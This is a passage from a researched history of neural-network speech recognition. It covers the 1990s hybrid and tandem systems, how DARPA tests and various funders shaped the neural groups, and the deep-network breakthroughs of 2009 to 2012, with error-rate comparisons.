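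The Cambridge group then improved ABBOT a good deal. *Recent improvements to the Abbot large vocabulary CSR system* describes gains from combining several networks, from better modelling of how long phones last, and from extending the search to vocabularies of 20,000 words and more. The group also found a compact way to add context, using the rule

P(phone and context | sound) = P(phone | sound) × P(context | phone, sound)

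The recurrent network supplied the first factor, and a small extra network for each phone supplied the second. With 527 context-dependent phones, this cut errors by 11% to 15% on three sets of test recordings from 1995.

The 1995 test had an unlimited vocabulary and used microphones that entrants had not seen in advance. Kershaw, Robinson and Renals report in *The 1995 ABBOT LVCSR System for Multiple Unknown Microphones* that ABBOT's official error rate was 19.8%, or 12.5% on the same task with the standard microphone. They say that ABBOT, even with context added, was about a tenth the size of a conventional HMM system.

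By then, ABBOT could adapt to a new speaker or microphone. The group added an input layer that rescaled and mixed the features before they reached the network, and trained only this layer on the new recordings, using ABBOT's own first transcription as the labels. Three rounds of this cut errors by 18% on the unknown microphones and 11% on the standard one. The method was roughly a neural equivalent of MLLR for GMMs, but it was slower because each round required backpropagation through the whole network.

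Broadcast news was much harder. The 1995 techniques, with a single network trained on business news, got 54.6% of words wrong on practice recordings of news programmes. New networks and a new language model, both trained on broadcasts, cut this to 42.7%, and adding context cut it to 37.5%. Cook, Kershaw and colleagues report in *Transcription of Broadcast Television and Radio News* that the official figure in the 1996 test was 34.7%. It ranged from 25.8% on prepared studio speech to 53.1% on passages with mixed difficulties, with 40.4% on telephone speech. The training recordings had arrived late, and the group did not adapt the system to the speakers in the test.

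### Bigger networks and more data

Cambridge, ICSI and the University of Sheffield entered the 1998 broadcast test together. Their system combined five networks at several stages and got 21.2% of words wrong on one half of the test and 19.6% on the other. Robinson and colleagues describe this as about 30% worse than the best systems. The best error rate NIST published for that test was 13.5%, which makes the system closer to 50% worse than the winner.

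They blame much of the gap on the lack of any adaptation to speakers and recording conditions. They had chosen to work on other things, and MLLR, the standard technique, does not apply to networks. In a talk that September, Ellis (1998), a researcher at ICSI, said that adaptation and related methods usually remove 10% to 20% of errors. That would have cut the neural system's error rate to between 16% and 18%, so the lack of adaptation explains a good part of the gap but probably not all of it.

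The neural system did run faster. A cut-down version that used only recurrent networks kept up with live speech on an ordinary desktop computer, but it made about 25% more errors than the full system.

People inside and outside the neural groups had worried that hybrids with one output per phone could not make use of large collections of speech, whereas Gaussian systems could always add more states and curves. To test this, the ICSI researchers on the same project trained 16 networks, covering every combination of four sizes (500 to 4,000 hidden units) and four amounts of speech (about 9 to 74 hours). Increasing the network and the data together lowered the error rate significantly over the whole range. The researchers then extended the experiment to 8,000 hidden units and 142 hours of speech.

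Ellis (1998), in *Broadcast News*, gives the error rates for one series of these networks, each with a single hidden layer:

| Hidden units | Hours of speech | Training time | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 37 | 4 days | 38.6% |
| 4,000 | 74 | 7 days | 35.3% |
| 8,000 | 142 | 21 days | 31.6% |

The first doubling removed 9% of the errors and the second removed 10%. The second figure slightly overstates the effect of size, because the group had also improved the training labels by then. An earlier round of relabelling, with no change in size, had cut the smallest network's error rate from 39.4% to 38.6%. The gain was also smaller in the combined system, which already relied partly on the recurrent networks.

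In *Size matters*, Ellis and Morgan (1999) said they were still surprised that such a simple system did so well. They also found diminishing returns for the largest systems. For a fixed amount of training time, about 25 training slices per weight worked best.

The result shows that the hybrids could still improve in 1999. It is weaker evidence that they were about to overtake GMMs, since Ellis noted in the September talk that researchers using other approaches were reaching similar conclusions about size and data, so more recordings would have helped both sides. The neural groups' machines also left little room for larger networks. The 8,000-unit network needed three weeks on special-purpose hardware, and the memory of another special machine limited the recurrent networks to 256 feedback values.

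Fifteen years later, when deep networks had taken over, *Building DNN Acoustic Models for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (2014) called the new systems "quite similar" to these older ones. It attributed the differences to computing power, more training data and better ways of adjusting the weights.

### Tandem systems

The neural method that did best in the 2000s kept the GMM. It came out of Aurora, a competition to set a telecommunications standard. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute wanted mobile phones to turn speech into feature vectors in a standard way and send them to a recogniser elsewhere on the network. Entrants could design the features, but the recogniser was a fixed GMM-HMM, so the rules excluded hybrids, which replace the GMM with a neural network.

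Hermansky, Ellis and Sharma got round this in *Tandem Connectionist Feature Extraction for Conventional HMM Systems* (2000) by using a network to produce the features. They first trained it to recognise phones, as in a hybrid. Most of its raw outputs lie very close to 0 or 1, and a GMM's bell curves fit such lopsided data poorly. Taking logarithms spreads the outputs out. They are also correlated, since a high value for one phone means low values for the rest, while the GMMs in common use treat the numbers in a feature vector as independent within each curve. Rotating the vector removes most of the correlation. The GMM-HMM then trains on the result as it would on any other measurements.

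Replacing a recogniser's standard features with a neural network's outputs removed 35% or more of its errors on strings of digits spoken in noise. Digits are a very small vocabulary, and gains that large rarely carry over to larger tasks. Later tandem systems added the network's outputs to the standard features instead of replacing them, and cut errors by roughly 10% on large tasks such as telephone conversations. The best systems on broadcast news had improved by more than that in the year to 1998.

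The tandem system suited a field that had spent years refining GMMs, because existing techniques such as models of phones in context and MLLR all still worked. A laboratory could add a network without giving anything up. The tandem system also improved on an already well-tuned system, much as the combined system had on Resource Management ten years earlier. But the GMM still did the scoring, so a tandem system's success did not show whether a network alone could score better.

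### How far behind were they?

On reading tasks with a 1,000-word vocabulary, the best hybrids did at least as well as the best GMM-HMMs. On business news in 1993 and broadcast news in 1998, they made about 50% more errors than the best GMM-HMM. That was a large gap in a field where a 10% cut in errors was worth publishing, and a company choosing a recogniser for a product in those years would have been right to choose a GMM-HMM. On telephone conversations, networks helped mainly by supplying features for GMMs.

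The neural systems matched or beat GMMs of similar complexity, improved the best GMM systems when combined with them, and were still getting better with size when the ICSI group ran out of computing power. They did worst where GMM systems had received the most engineering work, especially in adapting to speakers. We can't tell from the scores alone how much the neural systems were held back by the method itself and how much by the shortage of work on it.

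## What did tests and funding do to the neural groups?

The inventors of the hybrid thought that the usual way of judging speech research was holding back new methods. Hervé Bourlard argued this in a 1995 talk at Eurospeech, a European speech conference, and recommended that researchers be willing to make their recognisers worse.

### Why a new method usually starts out worse

Speech researchers normally pursued whatever lowered the word error rate. Bourlard (1995), in *Towards increasing speech recognition error rates*, argued that this habit often suppresses innovation, because years of tuning fit the parts of a recogniser to one another. In a GMM-HMM, for instance, engineers pick features that suit the bell curves, then a number of states that suits the features, then a language model weight that suits both. Eventually the system reaches a local minimum, where any small change raises the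 error rate even though a very different design might lower it. A really new method replaces a part that all the others have adapted to, so it will almost certainly raise the error rate at first.

Bourlard was willing to accept higher error rates because he thought the remaining problems in speech recognition would probably need new approaches, not because he thought high error rates were good in themselves. The areas he suggested included merging the sound model with the language model, training models to tell sounds apart, analysing longer stretches of sound, and searching for words in ways closer to human perception. He also questioned the Markov model. Some of his examples had succeeded, including one in which the error rate had gone up to 130%. Others were still raising the error rate when he gave the talk.

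The hybrid had gone through a similar stage. In an early paper on it, Bourlard and Morgan describe feeding the network's outputs straight into the HMM, which labelled more slices of sound correctly but got more words wrong. They then divided each output by that sound's share of the training data. Slice accuracy fell a little, but word recognition improved a lot, sometimes by 10% to 20%. A group that judged the hybrid by its first word scores would have given up just before making the change that improved them.

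Bourlard, Hermansky and Morgan (1996) expanded the talk into a 27-page article with the same title in the journal *Speech Communication*. The same issue printed replies, including two pages by Flanagan (1996) and four by Mariani, Gauvain and Lamel (1996), whose laboratory, LIMSI, took part in the American tests. The talk alone reveals one difficulty with the argument, which is that bad ideas also raise the error rate and far outnumber good ones. If almost every new method does badly at first, a bad first score is weak evidence against a method but not evidence for it.

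Other critics also doubted that small improvements would be enough. *Speech Recognition Technology*, a critique published by the National Academies, introduced two papers whose authors thought that machines made about ten times as many errors as people and that steady progress would close the gap. The critique argued that the gap was much larger and called for a revolution in thinking, with more basic research and less hurry to sell a deficient technology.

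### When does a newcomer overtake?

A funder could stop a good method too early. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the incumbent has a word error rate of 10% and removes 5% of its errors each year, while a newcomer starts at 15% and removes 15% of its errors each year.

| Year | Incumbent | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 15.0% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 12.8% |
| 2 | 9.0% | 10.8% |
| 3 | 8.6% | 9.2% |
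| 4 | 8.1% | 7.8% |
| 5 | 7.7% | 6.7% |

A funder who gives three-year grants and renews only the leader will drop the newcomer at year 3, about eight months before it takes the lead. In general, if the incumbent starts at error rate A and removes a fraction a of its errors each year, and the newcomer starts at B and removes a fraction b, the newcomer catches up after

t = ln(B/A) / ln((1 − a)/(1 − b))

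years, which is 3.6 here. The answer depends heavily on the newcomer's rate of improvement. If the newcomer removes 10% of its errors a year instead of 15%, it needs 7.5 years, and at 5% it never catches up. A method that starts at 130%, like the one in Bourlard's talk, would need 23 years at 15% a year, but only four if it halved its errors every year.

A funder might therefore prefer to judge methods by how fast they improve. Early gains can be misleading, though, because a new system often improves quickly while its builders fix simple mistakes, and then slows down.

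The real hybrids don't fit the example very well. In the 1993 business news test, they made about 55% more errors than the best GMM-HMM, close to the newcomer's starting gap of 50%. On broadcast news in 1998, they still made about 50% more. The tasks differed, so the comparison is rough, but the hybrids seem to have improved only about as fast as the leader over those five years. Keeping pace was an achievement for a few groups competing with most of the field, but a funder who projected those results forward would not have predicted that neural networks would take over.

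### How the incumbent's advantage builds up

The tests could put new methods at a disadvantage in several ways, and the evidence is better for some than for others.

A table of scores leaves out a lot about a piece of research. In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) trace the history of AI research through archives, publication counts and 45 interviews. They distinguish "organic" evaluation, in which scientists slowly weigh many qualities of a piece of work through peer review and citation, from "formal" evaluation, which quickly judges work on one or a few measures. DARPA's tests were formal and measured accuracy.

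Koch and Peterson say that machine learning papers later largely replaced the learning curve, a plot of accuracy against the number of training examples, with tables showing only accuracy. The difference would have mattered for the hybrids, because their ranking in the 1998 broadcast test showed only that they were well behind. ICSI's experiments with larger networks, which amount to a learning curve, showed that errors were still falling by about a tenth each time the network and the data doubled.

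A second disadvantage is that the incumbent recogniser's builders designed its parts to work together. *Pushing the Envelope—Aside* (Morgan, Zhu and colleagues, 2005) describes a project that fed recognisers information from much longer stretches of sound than usual. According to the paper, HMMs and the standard features, which came from short slices of sound, had "co-evolved", so testing new features with a standard HMM might hide some of their benefit.

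The trouble comes from overlap. A 25-millisecond slice that moves forward 10 milliseconds at a time shares 60% of its sound with the slice before it, and a half-second window moving at the same pace shares 98%. The HMM treats each window as new evidence, so it counts nearly the same evidence repeatedly, and engineers have to reduce the weight of that evidence artificially.

The group tried a different model with two linked chains of states, one for phones and a slower one for syllables. On a medium-sized vocabulary from Switchboard, this model did better than a standard HMM that received the long-window features as extra inputs. The best version ignored about two-thirds of the long-window measurements and kept only those that differed significantly from the last one. So testing the new features only in the standard recogniser would have understated their value, at least on that task. A similar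 problem had arisen with speaker adaptation in the hybrids.

A new part might also add little to a large recogniser, because the language model, speaker adaptation and other parts may already correct the errors it would have fixed. Morgan and colleagues tested this by adding features from neural networks to GMM-HMM systems of increasing size. The table shows their results on telephone conversations.

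| Hours of training speech | Error rate without the networks | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|
| 23 | 43.8% | 10.5% |
| 64 | 39.1% | 10.0% |
| 200, men only | 30.8% | 7.1% |
| 2,000 | 20.3% | 9.9% |

The relative gain hardly shrank, even though the last system was much better than the first. Some rows used different test sets, so the small variations mean little. The absolute gain, however, fell from about 4.6 to 2.0 percentage points, and anyone watching only that number might have thought the networks were becoming less useful.

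Size does create a practical problem, because a group needs access to a top system to show that a new part improves it. ICSI relied on SRI's recogniser for its hybrid experiments in the early 1990s and again for these tests a decade later. A small laboratory with a good idea but no such partner would have had to publish results from small tasks, which people had good reason to distrust.

Reviewers could add to the pressure. Koch and Peterson report that a state-of-the-art score gradually became necessary, though not sufficient, for acceptance at the main machine learning conferences. But reviewers were already hostile to unfashionable methods before that. IBM's translation group met this hostility in 1988, and an agreed score would have helped the group.

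The effect on students is the most plausible of these mechanisms but has the least direct evidence. Koch and Peterson argue that if a low error rate makes a result important, "the safest career choice" is to make a small improvement to the best existing system. They are writing about the years after 2012, when neural networks had become the incumbent, but the same reasoning should apply to a doctoral student in speech in 1995. In the invented example, a student who chose the newcomer would have trailed the incumbent for more than three and a half years, most of a doctorate.

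### The tests also helped outsiders

The GMM-HMM's predecessors benefited from a shared test. According to Koch and Peterson, the first of DARPA's new competitions, in 1987, matched a rule-based recogniser from Raj Reddy's team at CMU against an HMM from BBN. The HMM won narrowly, which surprised everyone involved. Five more teams joined the next year, and the HMM beat the rule-based system decisively. John Makhoul, who helped build BBN's system, recalls that linguists had called HMMs "dumb engineering". After years of argument, the competitions settled the dispute with a crude count of wrong words.

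By 1991, DARPA was funding ten spoken-language groups at once, so the system was less harsh by then than Koch and Peterson suggest when they say that the winner of a competition received the grant.

Neural groups could lose these tests and carry on. ABBOT's builders entered at least four between 1993 and 1998 without leading a main ranking. ICSI even took Bourlard's argument to DARPA. In *Reducing errors by increasing the error rate*, published in the proceedings of a DARPA workshop, Morgan, Ellis and colleagues presented a hybrid for broadcast news that used an unusual set of features, which they combined with conventional models.

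The tandem system came directly out of the Aurora competition, even though Aurora's rules excluded hybrids. A competition that fixed the features and left the recogniser open would have favoured hybrids, so what organisers fix can matter as much as how they score the results.

Koch and Peterson's history is evidence that shared tests do not always produce a field with only one method. They searched 90,000 papers from 1993 to 2018 for keywords connected with five approaches to AI. Decision trees, support vector machines, Bayesian models and neural networks were each popular at times during the 1990s and 2000s. In 2013 the number of papers on neural networks began to rise sharply, while the number on the other methods stayed flat, so their share of the growing field shrank.

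They give two main reasons why several methods survived for so long even though methods were judged by test scores. Peer review and mathematical theory still rewarded other qualities, such as simplicity, and the methods were fairly close in accuracy with the data and computers of the time. Large datasets and graphics processors then gave deep learning a big advantage, and the emphasis on accuracy drew people towards it. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a later version of their argument, describes tests and deep learning as reinforcing each other.

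Speech does not fit this timeline, because the GMM-HMM dominated speech recognition from about 1990, in the middle of what Koch and Peterson describe as a varied period. Their publication counts would not have shown this, because none of the 14 conferences they searched was a speech conference. Speech may have differed because speech groups worked on a few tasks chosen largely by one funder, while machine learning researchers worked on many. Another possible reason is that the GMM-HMM was further ahead of its rivals than any method was in the wider field.

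Neural networks were also hard to train, which Koch and Peterson say was largely why people lost interest in them around 2000. Backpropagation did not guarantee the best solution, so researchers had to adjust their networks by trial and error and train them several times. Training was slow on ordinary processors, and custom parallel chips were too expensive for most groups. These problems would have discouraged many researchers even if DARPA had never held a test.

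When neural networks pulled ahead, shared tests helped them spread. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* calls the deep learning revolution "a triumph for the benchmarking enterprise". The revolution's best-known episode is the 2012 ImageNet competition in recognising objects in photographs, which a neural network won by a wide margin. A field that trusts a common score will tend to adopt a method quickly once it leads, but be slow to back it before then. How much that slowness harmed speech recognition depends partly on whether anyone else would fund neural networks while they were behind.

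### Who paid for the neural groups?

Several organisations paid for neural speech research from the start. The US Air Force sponsored the work in *HMM Speech Recognition with Neural Net Discrimination*, which used a neural network to correct an HMM's decisions. Apple gave Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto $50,000 a year in 1988 and 1989 for neural speech recognition. DARPA, whose tests supposedly shut neural networks out, helped fund ICSI's hybrid experiments on Resource Management through a contract awarded to SRI. Those experiments also drew on ICSI's own money, a European project, and fellowships from Britain and Argentina.

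The European project was WERNICKE, which ran from October 1992 to October 1995 under ESPRIT, the European Community's research programme for information technology. *A Neural Network Based, Speaker Independent, Large Vocabulary, Continuous Speech Recognition System* (Robinson, Almeida and colleagues, 1993) describes the project as bringing together groups from Europe and the United States to extend the hybrid to large vocabularies. The paper's 14 authors include Bourlard, Morgan, Renals and Robinson, so the project linked the people behind the Berkeley and Cambridge hybrids.

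A second European project, SPRACH, followed almost immediately. Sheffield University's *SPRACH* page gives the start date as 15 December 1995 and lists partners in Mons, Cambridge, Lisbon and Sheffield. The BBC, Daimler-Benz, the French company Thomson-CSF and the Italian laboratory CSELT advised the project. The partners planned to make hybrids easier to adapt to new subjects and to extend them to French and Portuguese. Hybrid work on French also went on in Switzerland, where Andersen trained networks on read speech for another project, THISL, in *Baseline System for Hybrid Speech Recognition on French*.

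The case for SPRACH relied partly on the American tests. CORDIS, the European Union's database of the research it funds, cites ARPA's business news recordings and a European comparison called SQALE as evidence that hybrids were "competitive state-of-the-art speech recognizers". The projects' own members probably wrote that description, which is flattering given the 55% gap in 1993. The description also emphasizes that hybrids used less computing time and memory, and that companies were interested in the technology. The European funder could therefore support hybrids without requiring the lowest error rate. CORDIS gives no budget for SPRACH, so its funding is hard to compare with DARPA's.

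DARPA paid for unusual methods again in 2002. Its new programme, Effective Affordable Reusable Speech-to-text (EARS), aimed to cut the error rate on conversations fivefold in five years. Morgan, writing in Speech Technology that year, put the error rate for telephone conversations at 25% to 30%, so the target was roughly 5% to 6%. According to the article, a separate part of EARS was for approaches that departed radically from existing algorithms, and those that succeeded would move into the mainstream effort later.

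The "Novel Approaches" component did fund a neural group. Morgan and colleagues began work under it at five sites in mid-2002. Their design divided half a second of sound into narrow frequency bands. A separate small network analysed each band, and another network combined the outputs to estimate which phone the speaker was saying. A further network also estimated the phone, using about a tenth of a second of conventional features. The recogniser merged the two sets of estimates, weighting each according to how uncertain it was, and added the result to a GMM-HMM's usual features, as in other tandem systems.

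In the 2004 NIST test, this cut the error rate of SRI's full system from 20.3% to 18.3%. The networks were large for their time, at about eight million weights each, and slow to train. They worked best when their size grew in proportion to the training data, so doubling the data meant doubling the network, which quadrupled the training time. The group kept training time manageable partly by using only a fraction of the recordings in the early rounds.

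EARS also let the group pursue ideas that did not yet match conventional methods. One of the group's newer ways of describing sound over time cut errors on a small test of spoken numbers from 5.9% to 5.3%. That was still worse than the 5.0% achieved with conventional features, but the group reported it as a promising start. Looking back at the "increasing error rates" paper, Morgan and colleagues said they had not meant the title literally and had always wanted better performance eventually. They said it had taken eight years for some of the gains they had glimpsed on small tasks to appear on large ones. That is much longer than a three-year grant, and the work that succeeded did not replace the GMM.

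### Was CIFAR almost the only backer?

A popular account of the revival mainly credits the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) with keeping neural networks alive. In this account, CIFAR gave a small group of believers about $10 million over ten years from 2004 and was almost the only organisation willing to back them.

CIFAR supported neural networks early. Sandusky (2024) says in CIFAR's own account, *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*, that Hinton joined its first programme in 1987 and also received support from Canada's Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council (NSERC). In 2004 Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others persuaded CIFAR to start a programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception, which Hinton led for ten years. Yann LeCun was also an early member. The programme held regular workshops and, from 2005, a week-long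 summer school, which began with 28 students chosen by competition. Such meetings can matter a good deal for an unfashionable method because they give young researchers colleagues who take it seriously.

The amount of CIFAR funding is less clear. Hinton's *Curriculum Vitae* (2015) lists $2.5 million from CIFAR for five years in 2004 and another $2.5 million for a five-year renewal in 2009. The total, $5 million, is half the figure usually given. The larger figure may include other costs, such as payments to members, or it may be a mistake. The CV also lists several other funders of Hinton's research.

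| Awarded | Funder | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Gatsby Foundation | Ten years' funding | £10 million |
| 2002 | NSERC | Research grant | $484,000 |
| 2002 | Canada Foundation for Innovation and an Ontario trust | Computers and software | $487,714 |
| 2002 | Canada Research Chair | Seven years in machine learning | $1.4 million |
| 2004 | CIFAR | Five-year programme, many researchers | $2.5 million |
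| 2007 | NSERC | Research grant | $610,000 |
| 2008 | NSERC | Joint grant with Richard Zemel | $194,000 |
| 2009 | CIFAR | Five-year renewal | $2.5 million |
| 2009 | Canada Foundation for Innovation and an Ontario trust | Computers | $94,028 |

The largest award came from the Gatsby Foundation, a British charity, in the year Hinton became founding director of the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit in London. Much of it probably paid for research other than neural networks for practical use, and Hinton returned to Toronto in 2001, so it should not count in full. There is less reason to discount the Canadian awards. Public bodies other than CIFAR awarded about $3.3 million for Hinton's work between 2002 and 2009. CIFAR's money had to support researchers across Canada and abroad, so Hinton's laboratory may well have received more from the other public bodies than from CIFAR.

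The claim that CIFAR was almost the only backer is wrong, both for neural networks in general and for Hinton's group. It is especially misleading for speech, where the European Union paid for hybrids in the 1990s and DARPA paid for very large networks in the two years before CIFAR's programme began. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that CIFAR ran a programme specifically for people interested in how brains and machines learn, let them set its direction, and renewed it after five years, before neural networks had won any major competition in speech or vision.

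CIFAR's proposal concentrated on how the brain learns and interprets visual information, and most of the programme's early workshops were about vision or general learning methods, so it was not aimed at speech recognition either. Hinton lists no grant specifically for speech recognition between Apple's second gift in 1989 and a $22,250 grant from Google in 2011. The Toronto students who beat the best results on TIMIT in 2009 were working in a laboratory whose funders had mostly paid for other research.

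## What brought neural recognisers back, and could it have happened sooner?

The networks that took over speech recognition grew out of a method for training deep networks that Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto published in 2006. The group developed the method mainly on images, and its students applied it to speech in 2009. By 2012 Microsoft, IBM and Google had all built large recognisers with such networks.

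### Training one layer at a time

Backpropagation can in principle train a network of any depth, but in the 1990s it rarely worked well on deep ones. It multiplies the error signal at each layer by the slope of the squashing function, which is never more than 1/4. Over seven layers, the slopes alone can shrink the signal to 0.25⁷, or about 0.00006, of its original size, so the lowest layers barely learn. Large weights can instead make the signal explode. Schmidhuber (2013), in *My First Deep Learning System of 1991*, credits his student Sepp Hochreiter with working out the cause in 1991.

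The 2006 method, called pretraining, gives each layer sensible weights before backpropagation starts. It builds the network from the bottom up, fitting each layer as a small model of its own called a restricted Boltzmann machine. The machine has visible units v, which hold the data, and hidden units h. In the basic version every unit is either on (1) or off (0), and connections run only between the two sets. Each combination of settings has an energy

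E(v, h) = −Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ − Σⱼ bⱼhⱼ − Σᵢⱼ vᵢhⱼwᵢⱼ

and a probability proportional to e^(−E), so combinations with low energy are the likely ones. Training adjusts the constants a and b and the weights w to make the real data likely.

Doing this exactly is very slow, so the Toronto group used a shortcut. The program sets the visible units to a training example and switches each hidden unit on or off at random, with a probability that depends on its inputs. It then works backwards from the hidden units to reconstruct the example, and computes the hidden units once more from the reconstruction. Each weight changes by

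Δwᵢⱼ = ε(⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩data − ⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩reconstruction)

where ε is a small step size and the angle brackets mean an average. Suppose a visible unit and a hidden unit are both on for 60% of the training examples but only 40% of the reconstructions. The weight between them then rises by 0.2ε, which makes the pair more likely to come on together next time.

Once one machine is trained, its hidden units supply the data for another machine above it, and engineers can repeat this for as many layers as they want. For speech, they then add an output layer with one output for each HMM state and run ordinary backpropagation through the whole stack. Only this last stage uses labels. Hinton and colleagues say that pretraining makes the last stage faster and reduces overfitting, in which a network learns chance features of its training examples.

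### A narrow win on TIMIT

The Toronto group presented its speech results at a workshop in 2009. Its networks had up to eight hidden layers with a few thousand units each, far more than the hybrids of the 1990s. Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury (2013), in *New Types of Deep Neural Network Learning for Speech Recognition*, say that the results were only slightly better than those of the best single rival, the hidden trajectory model. Li Deng and colleagues at Microsoft had designed that model to follow the smooth movements of speech over time.

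The 2012 review by Hinton and colleagues compares several systems' phone error rates on the same 192 TIMIT sentences. Some of the results are from after 2009.

| System | Phone error rate |
|---|---|
| Recurrent network, no pretraining | 26.1% |
| Hidden trajectory model | 24.8% |
| DNN with six hidden layers, no pretraining | 23.4% |
| The same, with pretraining | 22.4% |
| GMM-HMM with context and discriminative training | 21.7% |
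| DNN with eight hidden layers, pretraining and simpler features | 20.7% |

Pretraining improved the result by one percentage point here. The GMM-HMM in the table used discriminative training, which adjusts the bell curves to separate right answers from wrong ones. It did better than the DNN that used the same kind of features. Its builders had taken techniques from large-vocabulary systems, and achieved their improvement at about the same time as the Toronto group. Someone choosing between the methods in early 2010 would have had little reason to abandon GMMs.

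The DNN outperformed the GMM when it was given the energy in each frequency band directly. The standard features compress those energies into numbers that are roughly independent of each other, which suits the GMM's bell curves but discards information that a network can use. These features are a clear example of Bourlard's complaint that the other parts of a recogniser had been tuned to the GMM.

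Deng's group at Microsoft had a more specific reason to be interested. The researchers found that the network's mistakes were very different from those of their own model, a difference that an average score would have hidden. The network did worse on short vowels but much better on most other sounds. They traced its weakness on short vowels to the long stretch of sound it took in at once.

### Thousands of outputs

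Microsoft and Toronto researchers then worked together on recognising spoken searches from Bing's mobile phone service. They had 24 hours of training speech, with background music, accents and interruptions. Their network had five hidden layers of 2,048 units, took 11 slices of sound as input at a time and had 761 outputs, one for each tied state of the GMM-HMM it was compared with. It got 30.4% of sentences wrong, against 36.2% for the GMM-HMM.

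The hybrids of the early 1990s mostly used one output per phone. Yu, Seide and Li (2012) say in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* that researchers had long assumed a network could not model thousands of states accurately. The failed attempt at 200 outputs on Resource Management was some evidence for this, although that network had a single hidden layer and only a few hours of training speech.

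The Bing experiments showed that the finer outputs were crucial, partly because they give the network more to learn from. A choice among the 69 phones of the early hybrids carries at most 6.1 bits of information per slice, while a choice among 761 states carries up to 9.6. The states were also sensible categories, because researchers had spent years working out which contexts to pool in GMM-HMMs. Microsoft's original motive was partly commercial, since a network with the same states as the old system could use the decoding software that the industry had already paid for.

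The researchers also doubled the training speech to 48 hours. Using the extra recordings only for pretraining raised sentence accuracy from 69.6% to 69.8%, while using them with labels raised it to 71.7%. So even at this early stage, extra labelled speech helped the network more than extra pretraining did.

### Switchboard, 2011

In 2011, Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu of Microsoft applied the same method to Switchboard, training a network with seven hidden layers and 9,304 outputs on 309 hours of telephone conversations. On their main test set, the word error rate fell from 27.4% to 18.5%, a cut of about a third, which was exceptionally large for this field. Most of the gain remained on recordings that matched the training speech less well, with 26% fewer errors on voicemail and 28% fewer on teleconferences.

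Their results also show which parts of the recipe mattered. The table follows the system as they built it up.

| System | Adjustable numbers | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GMM-HMM | 29.4 million | 27.4% |
| One hidden layer, one slice at a time | 43.6 million | 29.4% |
| One hidden layer, 11 slices | 45.1 million | 25.7% |
| Seven hidden layers, 11 slices | 45.1 million | 19.6% |
| The same, with labels improved by the network itself | 45.1 million | 18.6% |
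| The same, with two-thirds of the weights removed | 15.2 million | 18.5% |
| GMM-HMM with 2,000 hours, speaker adaptation and several passes | 102.4 million | 18.6% |

An old-fashioned hybrid with one hidden layer and thousands of outputs beat the GMM-HMM by 1.7 points, a 6% reduction in errors. Rearranging the same number of weights into seven layers lowered the error rate by another six points. Pretraining contributed less than one point, and even less in networks with five or more hidden layers.

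### The large tasks compared

By 2012, three groups had tried DNNs on five large tasks. Hinton and colleagues report these error rates, which are per sentence for Bing and per word for the other tasks.

| Task | Hours of training speech | GMM-HMM | DNN | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard, first test set | 309 | 27.4% | 18.5% | 32% |
| Switchboard, second test set | 309 | 23.6% | 16.1% | 32% |
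| Google voice input | 5,870, and far more for the GMM-HMM | 16.0% | 12.3% | 23% |
| Bing voice search | 24 | 36.2% | 30.4% | 16% |
| YouTube | 1,400 | 52.3% | 47.6% | 9% |
| Broadcast News | 50 | 18.8% | 17.5% | 7% |

The gains vary widely, and speaker adaptation explains the pattern better than the amount of training speech does. On Broadcast News and YouTube, the GMM-HMMs adapted to each speaker, and the DNNs also received adapted features. The Switchboard and Google baselines did not adapt to speakers. Adaptation had been the hybrids' worst weakness in the 1990s, but Deng and colleagues found that it improved DNNs surprisingly little, probably because the lower layers already remove many of the differences between voices. The one-third cut in errors on Switchboard is partly the result of comparing the DNN with a GMM-HMM that lacked speaker adaptation, one of its most effective techniques.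 Compared with GMM-HMMs that used the full set of techniques, the early DNNs cut errors by closer to a tenth.

IBM also tried a tandem version on Broadcast News, feeding a GMM-HMM with features from a deep network. With 50 hours of speech, it matched the hybrid's error rate of 17.5%. With 430 hours, it lowered the error rate only from 16.0% to 15.5%. So as late as 2012 there was a reasonable case for keeping the GMM and adding a network to it.

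### Why companies switched so quickly

The new systems were hybrids, so a company could adopt one by replacing a single component of its recogniser and keeping the rest. The existing recogniser also supplied the training labels, and better labels produced a better network, so the labs with the best GMM-HMMs had a head start.

DNNs could still have been too slow to use. A DNN uses almost all its weights on every slice of speech, while engineers had learned to skip most of a GMM's bell curves. One early DNN system took 1.6 seconds to recognise a second of speech, which is too slow for a phone. Storing the weights in eight bits and using special instructions on an ordinary processor cut this to 0.21 seconds without any loss of accuracy. DNNs also gained little from adapting to each speaker, so a service could skip that step and answer sooner.

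The shared tests made the result hard to dismiss. Outsiders could not check the first large success, which used Bing's private recordings, but Switchboard was a public test on which the strongest groups in the field had spent years lowering the error rate with GMMs. When a network trained on 309 hours matched the error rate of an elaborate GMM-HMM trained on 2,000, every speech group knew how much work it had taken to reach that error rate with GMMs. Google and IBM then found gains on their own tasks, and Google's Android launch came only about a year after the Switchboard result.

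### The case that it had to wait

Hinton and colleagues say that in the early 1990s "neither the hardware nor the learning algorithms were adequate" for training deep networks on a lot of data. *Building DNN Acoustic Models for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* says that computing power and training data severely limited progress, and that modern networks typically had 10 to 100 times as many parameters as those in the original hybrids. Yu and colleagues say that pretraining and affordable graphics processors were key to the return of neural recognisers.

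The explanation that better algorithms brought neural recognisers back has not held up well. In 2013 Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury wrote that pretraining is unnecessary when there is a very large amount of labelled speech. In that case it mainly gives the starting weights about the right scale, which engineers can do directly by choosing the random starting weights carefully. Even a network with two hidden layers and no pretraining, which needed no idea from 2006, could beat a state-of-the-art GMM-HMM once it had context-dependent outputs.

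Speech researchers had enough data in the late 1990s to discover that deep networks were better, so a shortage of data explains less of the delay than one might expect. The 2011 result used 309 hours of Switchboard, and Lippmann had listed up to 240 hours of it in 1997. The Bing network learned from only 24 hours, less than ICSI was using in 1998. More speech did help, as Google's 5,870 hours suggest.

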